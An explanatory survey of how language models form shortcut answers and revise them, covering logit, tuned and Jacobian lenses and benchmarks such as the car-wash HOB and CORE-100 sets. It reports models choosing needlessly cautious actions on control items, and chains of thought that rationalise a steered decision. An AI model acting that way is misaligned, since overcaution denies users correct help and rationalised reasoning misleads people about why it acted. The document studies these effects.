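# Shortcut answers and later revision in language model reasoning

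## Shortcut answers, revisions and where a model computes further

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, computing each piece through a long series of numerical steps. Researchers can check which answer the model favors partway through those steps, and it is not always the one the model finally gives. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) asked a model how starfish are classified, in a question that also pointed out that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability roughly evenly across four options, then leaned towards "fish", and ended on the correct answer, "echinoderm".

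In that example, the question contains the word "fish", both on its own and inside "starfish". This is a *surface cue*, a feature that suggests an answer without settling it. Common associations, such as the one between a state and its biggest city, are also surface cues. The *shortcut answer* is the one the model would give if it followed only the cue, here "fish". An *intermediate answer* is one that someone reads from the model before it finishes computing. A *revision* is a lasting change from one intermediate answer to another as the model computes further on the same input. A brief switch doesn't count, because two nearly tied answers can swap places many times without any meaningful change. A *harmful revision* replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

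In the starfish case, the readings show only that an early answer existed. Testing whether the word "fish" produced that answer requires comparison questions without the cue. Determining whether the later steps corrected the answer, rather than merely shifted it to another option, requires knowing how often such changes end on the right answer and whether stopping early would have reduced accuracy.

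### From a text to the next token

Software first splits a text into *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of longer ones and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received. The vector at one position after a given layer is the *hidden state* there. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, write a layer's update as hₗ = fₗ(hₗ₋₁), where fₗ stands for everything layer l does.

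The model multiplies the last hidden state by the *output matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, and the model picks its next token from these probabilities. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*. Each pass yields one token, so generating a twenty-token sentence takes twenty passes.

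To say that a model "favours" an answer is therefore to say something modest: the answer's token has a higher probability than its rivals. The hidden state after an early layer has the same length as the one after the last layer, so nothing stops a researcher from multiplying it by the output matrix ahead of time. A *lens* is a method of this sort, which turns a hidden state into probabilities over words. (Training fits the output matrix to the last layer only, which is one reason to treat early readings with care.)

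### Layers, loops and written tokens

There are three places where a model can compute further on a question, and they differ in what they can undo.

The simplest place for a model to compute further is in its later layers. A Llama model with 32 layers that leans towards "fish" after layer 10 still has 22 layers left. Each adds something to the hidden state, so a later layer can strengthen, cancel or overwrite the leaning at the same position. The printed answer doesn't show whether this happened. The number of layers is fixed, though, so a hard question gets only as many as an easy one.

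A *looped model* gets around that limit by passing its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. In Huginn, the model from the starfish example, two layers prepare the input, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the result into probabilities. With thirty loops, the model runs 124 layer steps (2 + 30 × 4 + 2) but stores only eight layers. A later loop can overwrite the answer favored earlier, just as a later layer can. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers were trained to read the state after any of them. Reading the state after loop 7 therefore gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

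A model can also compute further by writing. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, reasoning that they write out before the final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats it as a sequence of sentences R₁, R₂, … Rₙ followed by an answer A, with special markers between the two parts in recent models. This route differs from the others in having a bottleneck between steps. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), each step of written reasoning has to collapse into a single token, which the model then reads back as ordinary text. Once a model has written that starfish are fish, no later layer can remove the words. The model can write a correction after them, but every later pass has both the error and the correction in its context. This permanence is also useful, because a correct intermediate result stays available for as long as the model needs it.

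Some designs fall in between. *The Weight of Silence* works with one called Coconut, which feeds the hidden state back in as the input for the next position instead of picking a word. The hidden state can in principle represent several candidates at once, whereas a written token represents only one.

The three routes also nest inside one another. A model takes 500 forward passes to write a 500-token chain of thought, and its answer can change from layer to layer within each pass.

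Written reasoning complicates the phrase "on the same input" in the definition of revision, because each token the model writes becomes input to its next pass. The sensible rule is to count only text from outside the model as new input. A model that writes "fish", keeps writing, and ends with "echinoderm" has therefore revised its answer. If it switches only after a user objects, it may be using information in the objection or merely deferring to the user, and either way the switch doesn't show what the model's own further computation would have done. A search result that arrives midway is also new input. Two separate runs with different answers don't count as a revision, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. Looped models are the clearest case, because the question stays the same while the loops run.

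### Three accounts of the path to an answer

Take a *conflict item*, a test question on which the shortcut answer is wrong, and follow the two candidates as the model computes. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, do this with a single number per layer:

gap = log p(right answer) − log p(shortcut answer)

The gap is positive while the right answer is ahead and negative while the shortcut answer is ahead. The comparison is a *control item*, a matched question on which the cue is absent or points to the right answer. Three accounts predict different values for the gap.

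Computation may gradually sharpen one answer. In that case, the gap starts near zero, because the model has little information to use, and then grows. A misleading cue may slow the growth, so conflict items should lag behind control items, but the shortcut answer never leads for long. A smooth average curve isn't enough to show that the change is gradual, because the mean would also rise gently if each of a hundred questions flipped abruptly at its own layer.

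Alternatively, the shortcut answer may take the lead before later computation overturns it. If so, the gap on conflict items should go negative for a stretch, cross zero, and stay positive, while control items show no such dip. A model stopped before the crossing should also give the shortcut answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) argues for something close to this under the name "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers, which have gathered little context, push frequent tokens to the top as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them with tokens that suit the context. But a frequent token isn't necessarily a shortcut answer, since a word like "the" can lead in an early layer without anything in the question suggesting it.

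The remaining possibility is that the model settles on an answer early and only elaborates it afterwards. The gap soon reaches its final sign and keeps it, whether the answer is right or wrong. The *commitment point* is the layer, loop or written step after which the leading answer no longer changes. Here it comes early, and stopping the computation after that point doesn't change the answer. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports this pattern in small transformers, both when they plan a rhyme and when they recall a fact. The model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention carries that commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it even when it is wrong.

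There is similar evidence for written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on hidden states to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the hidden states along the direction that encodes the decision. This flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often rationalised the flip. The early signal looks much like a decision where the push flipped 79% of examples. The 7% result means either that the push was too weak or that the early signal does little to determine the behaviour.

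Different models can follow different paths on the same task. Hu and colleagues tested models on capitals that are not the largest city, such as Springfield, Illinois, where Chicago is the tempting answer. GPT-2, the smallest model they tested, favored the largest city at every layer. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favored it in the intermediate layers and then switched to the capital. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favored the capital throughout. That would fit either early settlement or gradual sharpening, because the sign of the gap between the two answers can't distinguish them. Which account is right seems to depend on the model, and probably on the question, so one account may not fit all language models.

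Some results don't fit any of the three neatly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked how four models ranked the option letters of four-choice questions from layer to layer. The ranking was close to chance up to a certain layer, then abruptly settled. In the clearest case, a Qwen model on a set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 26% just before that layer, 87% just after it and 86% at the end. There was no early favourite to overturn and no gradual change, and a jump at layer 25 is hard to call early. But they tracked only the letters, so a model that already leaned towards the content of one option but had not yet connected it with a letter would have produced the same results.

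Each account also has to specify where the computation takes place. A model might overturn "fish" between two layers of one pass and then write three paragraphs in favour of "echinoderm". This is an overturned shortcut when examined layer by layer, but someone who looked only at the text would think the answer was settled early. Being able to read an answer from the hidden state also does not by itself show when the model decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports experiments in which a readout of the final answer from the hidden state was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. A reading that high may mean only that the model is about to write the word, though the paper also reports a setting in which this does not hold.

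### The bat and the ball

The idea that slow thinking can correct a quick wrong answer comes from psychology, where the usual example is a puzzle about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* suggests that people think of 10 cents because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. *Dual-process theory* attributes the error to fast, effortless thinking (System 1), which proposes an answer that slow, effortful thinking (System 2) may or may not check. PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers* reports an experiment in which 21% of participants solved the problem, compared with 98% for a control version about a magazine and a banana.

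People who get the problem wrong often seem to sense that something is off. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), which reports that experiment, found that they were less confident in their wrong answer than in their answer to the control version. *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) had found the same drop with problems that set a stereotype against the make-up of a group. For example, a beer-drinking engineering student drawn at random from 995 women and 5 men is most likely a woman. Adults who answered "man" were less confident than on versions where the numbers and the stereotype agreed, but thirteen-year-olds showed no such drop. However, *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) found that students gave wrong answers to puzzles of the bat-and-ball type with about as much confidence as they gave correct answers to general-knowledge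 questions. The findings are compatible if people are less confident in a wrong answer than in their answer to a matched control, but still very confident.

Sensing a conflict does not reliably lead to a revision either. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on this one problem. Their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), reports that the wrong intuition often persists despite whatever reflection they could induce. Other psychologists have asked people to answer the same problem twice, first under time pressure and then after free reflection. Those who ended with the right answer had often given it the first time. So even people do not always reach a correct answer by overturning a shortcut.

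*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models human thought on a language model and explains fast and slow thinking without positing two separate systems. In this account, fast thinking is a short chain of thought or none, and slow thinking is a long one. People feel conflict when the network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations at once. A longer chain can also add bias when it serves to defend a belief the person already holds. This is a theory about people, and it would take experiments to show that any particular model works that way.

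A similar trajectory doesn't establish a similar process. The gap is one number per layer, and different mechanisms can push it below zero and back up. "Chicago" might lead midway because it is a common word in the training text, because it is strongly associated with Illinois, or because attention has yet to bring in the word "capital". Only the association is much like a human intuition. Still, Hu and colleagues found that adding measures of how an answer develops across layers to the model's final output improved predictions of human accuracy and effort. They compare summary measures of whole trajectories, not particular layers with particular moments of human thought.

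## Test questions that set a misleading cue against the right answer

To find out whether a cue produced an answer, researchers need questions on which the cue and the right answer disagree. An early and much-used collection is HANS, which Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an item of this type: does "The judge and the president advised the scientist" imply that "The scientist advised the judge"? It doesn't, but every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication will answer yes. (Pairs of Quora questions that share most of their words but ask different things pose the same problem.)

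*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains two narrower cues that HANS also covers. In one, the second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first, as when "The judge near the doctor slept" seems to imply "The doctor slept". In the other, those words also form a complete grammatical unit in the first sentence, as "the doctor slept" does in "If the doctor slept, the judge left".

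*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a small model from 2018, got 84.6% of ordinary test pairs right after training on a large general set of sentence pairs, but only 52.4% of HANS pairs. A model that always answered yes would score about 50% on HANS, because the second sentence follows from the first in about half of the pairs. BERT scored 9.5% on the pairs where the words overlap and the answer is no, though this figure varied a lot between training runs. The overall score hides that failure. Training the model to rely less on known shortcuts raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, again with wide variation, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by less than one point. This suggests that BERT could judge many of these sentences and that the shared words had misled it.

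### A family of questions about a car wash

In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed the question into the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, in *The Model Says Walk*.

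In the conflict item, which comes first, the user needs the car washed before a road trip and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash five minutes away. The short distance is the surface cue for the shortcut answer, "walk", but the right answer is "drive". The question must not mention that the car has to come along, because the item tests whether the model works that out.

The control item keeps the distance but changes the errand, so that the user only wants to pick up a gift card from the counter. The cue now points to the right answer, "walk". Ideally nothing else changes, since any other difference between the two questions could explain a difference in the answers. HOB doesn't meet this standard, because its gift-card version also replaces the road trip with a friend's birthday. In a stricter set that Li and colleagues built later, one control item differs from its conflict item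 by a single word, "lamp" instead of "couch", which makes the object light enough to carry.

Further versions vary the strength of the cue by placing the car wash 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. If a short distance causes the errors, they should become rarer as the distance grows. The right answer has to stay the same throughout, which can be hard to arrange. In another series, Li and colleagues gave a nearby shop names that sounded more and more suited to a tire repair, ending with a full-service gas station with a car care center. Such a place might well repair tires, so they drew no conclusion from that series.

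The car-wash question usually lists walking before driving, so a model that preferred the first option would fail it even if it ignored the distance. Shuffling the options removes this explanation. In the stricter set, the answer that meets the hidden requirement comes first in 43 scenarios and second in 57.

A wrong answer points to a shortcut only if the model has learned the fact it needed. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that invite planning or arithmetic for a task that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. For some of the failures, they then asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, and the models could often supply it. During the task itself, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but complied with the request anyway on 44.0% of the questions, and identified it and declined on only 27.1%. The best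 of the twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but this doesn't measure everyday performance because Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had failed.

Even a good question is not enough for a test on its own, because results can vary widely with the prompt around it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in 20 of 20 trials when the prompt contained only a reasoning template called STAR. With the same template inside two longer prompts, it did so in 6 of 20 trials for one prompt and in none for the other. In the set with 6 correct answers, seven responses mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those also recommended driving. A model can state the decisive fact and still give the shortcut answer, or give the right answer without stating the fact.

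Researchers have applied the same recipe to capital cities, animals, syllogisms and negated sentences.

### How far the cue moves the answer

HOB contains 142 conflict items and 141 control items. Most of the remaining prompts vary the strength of the cue or how explicitly the question states the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues gave each prompt to 14 models ten times and had another model grade the answers. On the conflict items, the models averaged 84.2%.

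The models erred most often on what Li and colleagues call *presence constraints*, which require some object to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Accuracy was 61.5% on these, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% in the other four families of requirements. Those families cover means that can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), violated preconditions (driving on a flat tire), services that a business doesn't offer, and missed steps or opening hours. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. The models therefore don't generally fail to notice unstated requirements.

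For 19 scenarios, HOB has a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened, and rose at both steps for 12 of the 14 models. This is good evidence that the cue causes some of the errors. It doesn't show that the models think about the car more when the cue is weak, because a distance of two miles is itself a reason to drive.

Li and colleagues then examined the car-wash question more closely in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They made each model answer at once, without written reasoning, and computed

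score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

This score is the gap from the previous section with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the shortcut answer leads. At 100 metres, "walk" led in all six phrasings of the question for six of the seven models. The tests also covered distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near.

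If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay negative at every distance. It didn't do so in the six failing models. In all seven, the score fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, only lower by a roughly constant amount:

score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop − a fixed shift

The need for the car shifts the answer towards driving, but a short distance shifts it towards walking, and the answer depends on which effect is larger. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so it still strongly preferred walking. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.9 and −2.1, so it preferred driving to the car wash. Changing the errand moved both models by a similar amount (3.5 and 3.0). GPT-OSS-120B got the car-wash question right because its preference for walking was already slight, without being much more affected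 by the need for the car than Qwen3-32B was.

GPT-OSS-120B also scored only 31.7% on HOB's presence items, which allowed free-form answers. The contrast shows that one right answer is weak evidence of a model's ability, but not that answering in free form made the model do worse, because the two tests use different questions and grading.

### Right answers from a habit of expecting a trap

A model can answer "drive" without considering where the car is. Perhaps it has learned that short questions like this one usually contain a catch, or that driving is the safer recommendation. It would then also wrongly tell someone to drive 50 metres to get a gift card.

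The control items in HOB suggest that this happens. Accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models when the hidden requirement was absent, and the average dropped from 84.2% to 73.9%. The three exceptions had the lowest scores on the conflict items. That fits, because a model that usually follows the cue does well when the cue is right. But Li and colleagues don't treat these figures as proof. Only 4 of the 100 pairs they audited met their later standard for a minimal edit, and human graders agreed less with the automatic grader on the control items than on the others.

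They therefore built the stricter set, CORE-100, which consists of 100 scenarios with closely matched conflict and control items. Five people rated each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Call the action that respects the hidden requirement the cautious one. The measure is then

selectivity = P(cautious answer on the conflict item) − P(cautious answer on the control item)

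A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that never gives it. A model that gives it exactly when the requirement applies scores 1.

| | Cautious answers on conflict items (right) | Cautious answers on control items (wrong) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
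| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models that Li and colleagues tested made the unnecessary cautious choice more often than they missed a requirement that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the conflict items but came fourth on selectivity. The car-wash problem also persisted. In one scenario, the user wants new tires fitted at a shop across the street, and the models chose driving in only 46% of their answers on average. The human figures are somewhat biased in people's favor, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

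When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to first imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was missing, its rate of unnecessarily cautious answers rose by 31 percentage points. Its accuracy on the conflict items barely changed, so testing the prompt on those items alone would have missed the harm. Telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by at most 0.013.

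These experiments show that the models lean towards caution, but the reason is less certain. A model may be responding to signs of a trick question, favouring the safer action in general, or repeating a solution to the viral question from its training text. The last possibility is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training text. Control items reduce this problem, since a model that has only memorised "drive" will fail the gift-card version.

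*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), which has no such protection, contains 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. Another asks whether to google troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when the internet is down. Accuracy among eight Claude and GPT models ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Accuracy averaged 40% on questions about an object that has to be present, tied with one other category for the lowest score. This agrees with HOB's result for presence constraints.

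But *BrainBench* has no matched control items, so its scores can't show whether a model noticed the boat or just expected a trick question. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points in both models that Tang tested with and without it, but lowered accuracy in some categories. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 26.7 points on naive physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word. These losses look like harmful revisions, and Tang attributes them to overthinking, but they are weak evidence for that. Each category has five questions, and although the paper describes ten runs per question, its total of 300 responses per model implies only three. The 20-point loss is then a difference of three responses out of fifteen. Tang also didn't collect an answer before the thinking began, so we don't know whether the same run started with the right answer.

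### Riddles with a memorised solution

Altered riddles are used to study contamination, which is usually treated as a nuisance that inflates scores. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

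Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with extended thinking off and instructions to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who answered six questions each, got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from an inventive reading when a literal one was enough, such as supposing that a horse had an unusual name.

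Whether a question counts as a conflict item depends on what the solver has already learned. The original riddle is a conflict item for a person meeting it for the first time, because they are tempted to take "Sunday" literally. For a model that has read the riddle many times, the familiar wording is the surface cue and the remembered solution is the shortcut answer. That answer is right for the original riddle, which is therefore the control item, and wrong for the altered riddle, which is the conflict item.

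Fascendini and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and the models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them. More usefully, the study also compared riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds multiplied by 1.43) and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly (odds multiplied by 0.76). If the memorised riddles were just easier, their altered versions should not have been harder. A general expectation of traps doesn't explain the difference well either, since all the altered questions look like riddles. Retrieving a stored solution explains it better, although it need not account for every error.

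The models adapted somewhat, using an inventive reading on 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading in the large majority of cases.

### Cognitive reflection questions

The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs to the *cognitive reflection test*, a family of questions that psychologists use to measure whether people check a tempting first answer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a new question of this type to have an obvious but wrong answer, to have a single right answer that can be reached by reflection, and to differ substantially from published questions to guard against contamination.

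Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski wrote 150 such questions for tests published in 2023. People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time, and a version of GPT-3 did so 80% of the time. ChatGPT with GPT-4 never did, and it answered 96% of the questions correctly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, gave the same questions to Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each listed option without writing any reasoning. They presented each question's four options in four different orders. Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time. It also scored 96% on control versions in which the tempting answer was correct, so it wasn't simply avoiding tempting answers.

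The result is hard to compare with the earlier ones because it came from multiple-choice questions, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues had asked for open answers. A solver who is given options can check that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat add up to $1.10 without having to work out the 5 cents. The questions had also been public for about three years by then.

Jev followed shortcuts elsewhere. In a text game about household chores, it tended to choose commands that named an object or place in the task description. It was right 99% of the time when such a command was correct and 36% of the time when it wasn't. For example, when the task was to put a clean knife in the drawer and Jev was holding an unwashed one, it went to the drawer instead of the sink. Nearly perfect scores on reflection questions therefore don't mean that a model resists surface cues in general.

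Some recent models do give the tempting wrong answers, but they did so while playing characters, which makes the answers difficult to interpret. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) asked models to play hundreds of simulated people, each with a stated age group, personality and level of cognitive reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every reflection question correctly, whatever its character's level of cognitive reflection. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer to 33.3% of the questions on an established test, the same rate as people once the researchers had adjusted for those who already knew the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting answer once in 2,400 responses.

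Claude Sonnet 5 may have given the tempting answers by mistake, or it may have been imitating an unreflective person. Two findings favour imitation. Turning extended thinking off removed most of the tempting answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If those answers were quick reactions that thinking corrects, turning it off should have produced more of them. The characters' scores on two reflection tests also had correlations of 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 among people. The model seems to set a level of cleverness for each character and answer every question at that level. A study of shortcuts should question the model directly, as HOB does.

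### One right answer or several

The questions so far are meant to be *misleading*, with a cue that suggests one answer when a different one is right. An *ambiguous* question has more than one defensible answer. The two types are easy to confuse. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one solution per riddle, but found that some riddles had other logically valid solutions. For example, if three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet, the umbrella may be large, or it may not be raining. Accepting valid alternatives raised people's accuracy on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, so a good part of their apparent failure came from an answer key that was too narrow.

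Li and colleagues excluded scenarios from CORE-100 if both actions remained acceptable. They dropped one scenario because household bleach can be used to chlorinate a pool. Tang, by contrast, did not test the *BrainBench* questions on a group of people. Every model got three of the questions wrong in every run, and without human answers nobody can tell whether those three are especially hard or have debatable answers in the key.

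A change of answer can be a correction only if the question has a right answer. On a misleading question, a lasting move from the shortcut answer to the right one is a correction, and a move in the other direction is a harmful revision. On an ambiguous question, a model that goes from "the umbrella is large" to "it isn't raining" has only changed its preference, though the change can still show which cue mattered at which moment. Garden-path sentences are a mixed case because they allow several readings up to a certain word and only one after it.

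Even with well-made items, final answers are better evidence that a model used a shortcut than that it didn't. If a model tells the user to walk to the car wash, gets the gift-card version right and makes fewer such errors as the distance grows, the distance very probably misled it. A right answer is harder to interpret, because a model that replies "drive" may have favoured driving from its first layers, or it may have leaned towards walking until a late layer or a sentence of written reasoning reversed it.

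## Reading an answer before the model gives it, and measuring a change

A lens can show whether a model that answers "drive" leaned towards "walk" earlier in its computation. The three lenses in common use all finish by multiplying by the model's output matrix, but they process the hidden state differently before that step, so a top-ranked word doesn't mean the same thing in each.

### The logit lens

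The oldest lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT*. It does nothing to the hidden state that the model wouldn't do at the end anyway:

logit lens at layer ℓ: p = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W is the output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its last hidden state before the output matrix. In the largest version of GPT-2, hₗ has 1,600 numbers, and W turns them into 50,257 scores, one per token. (A score of this kind is called a *logit*, hence the name.)

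Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the formula gives the output the model would produce if every layer after ℓ added nothing.

The blog post applies the lens to GPT-2 as it reads the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the intermediate layers favored "million". The final layers switched to a comma, which was also wrong, since the text continues with "billion". More generally, the first layers often gave nonsense, later ones words of the right type, and the last ones better guesses.

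The lens was not guaranteed to work. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and it would give the same answers while the lens returned gibberish until the end. *interpreting GPT* suggests that real models mostly avoid this because adding to a vector tends to preserve its coordinate system, and because a common training penalty on large weights encourages many small changes over a few big ones. Even so, a strange reading from layer 3 may come from a format the output matrix wasn't trained to decode rather than from a strange guess.

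The lens can also miss information that the model contains. The post gives GPT-2 a sentence that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens's output until the last few layers. The model must have stored some record of the word to copy it, but the lens doesn't show that record as a prediction at the position where the word should repeat.

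### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* tries to fix the format problem by translating each layer's hidden state before the output matrix reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, give the formula as

tuned lens at layer ℓ: p = softmax(W(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

where Aₗ is a square matrix and bₗ a vector, with a separate pair for each layer. Training runs the model on many texts and adjusts A and b until the lens comes as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

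divergence = Σ p_final(w) · log(p_final(w) / p_lens(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. It does not depend on the right answer, so if the model ends on "Chicago", training pushes the lens towards "Chicago" whether or not that is correct.

This makes the tuned lens a forecast of the final answer from an earlier state, which is a problem for anyone looking for revisions. Suppose a model ends with 90% on "Springfield" and 10% on "Chicago", but at layer 15 it favors "Chicago" by 90 to 10. A lens that shows this accurately has a divergence of 1.76 from the final output, compared with 0.37 for a lens that gives 50 to 50 and zero for one that already gives "Springfield" 90%. Training therefore penalizes the accurate lens most. If the training texts contain many such questions, the lens can learn to translate a lean towards "Chicago" as "Springfield".

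Deng (2026) seems to have run into this in *Wrong Before Right*. On questions whose answer depends on a word such as "not", the logit lens showed the middle layers favoring the wrong answer. This effect was smaller with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of question, but it returned with one trained on unrelated general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the later correction. That is plausible, though a lens trained on unrelated text might also translate the test questions badly and so repeat some of the logit lens's mistakes. Either way, the choice of training text can change the result.

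Hu and colleagues repeated their layer analysis with the tuned lens on those of their models that already had one, and the results were reassuringly similar to those from the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the newest lens. It is designed to find the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, rather than to match the model's final answer.

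Take one number in the hidden state after some layer and raise it slightly. This changes the numbers in the last hidden state, both at the same position and at later positions in the text. The size of each change relative to the nudge is a derivative. With 1,600 numbers at each end there are 1,600 × 1,600 derivatives, or about 2.6 million, and the table that holds them is the *Jacobian*. The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general effect of a state with whatever that prompt happens to need. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts:

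Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

Jacobian lens at layer ℓ: p = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The averaged table stands in for all the remaining layers. It is fixed once and then applied to any new hidden state.

A high-ranking word is one that the state, across contexts in general, makes the model more likely to say at some point, so it may not be the model's current answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted to five. But the lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token.

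For the car-wash question, "walk" at the top of a Jacobian lens's output could mean that the model currently prefers walking. It could equally mean that the model is about to write "you could walk, but the car has to come too", or only that walking is the topic. The logit lens is better suited to studying revisions because it predicts the next token. The Jacobian lens is better at showing that an idea is active before the model writes it.

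The lens also works well only across some of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and Barez and colleagues put its useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92% of the depth. The lens works with single tokens, so "photo" could mean a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism".

A less obvious limit comes from the averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They work out how strongly the lens responds to a given direction in the hidden state:

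response = average size of the effect × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a direction raises the score for "walk" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is +1 and the average size is 2, so consistency across contexts is 0.5. If the effects were +2 and −2, the consistency would be 0, and the lens would show no effect even though the direction changed the score in every context.

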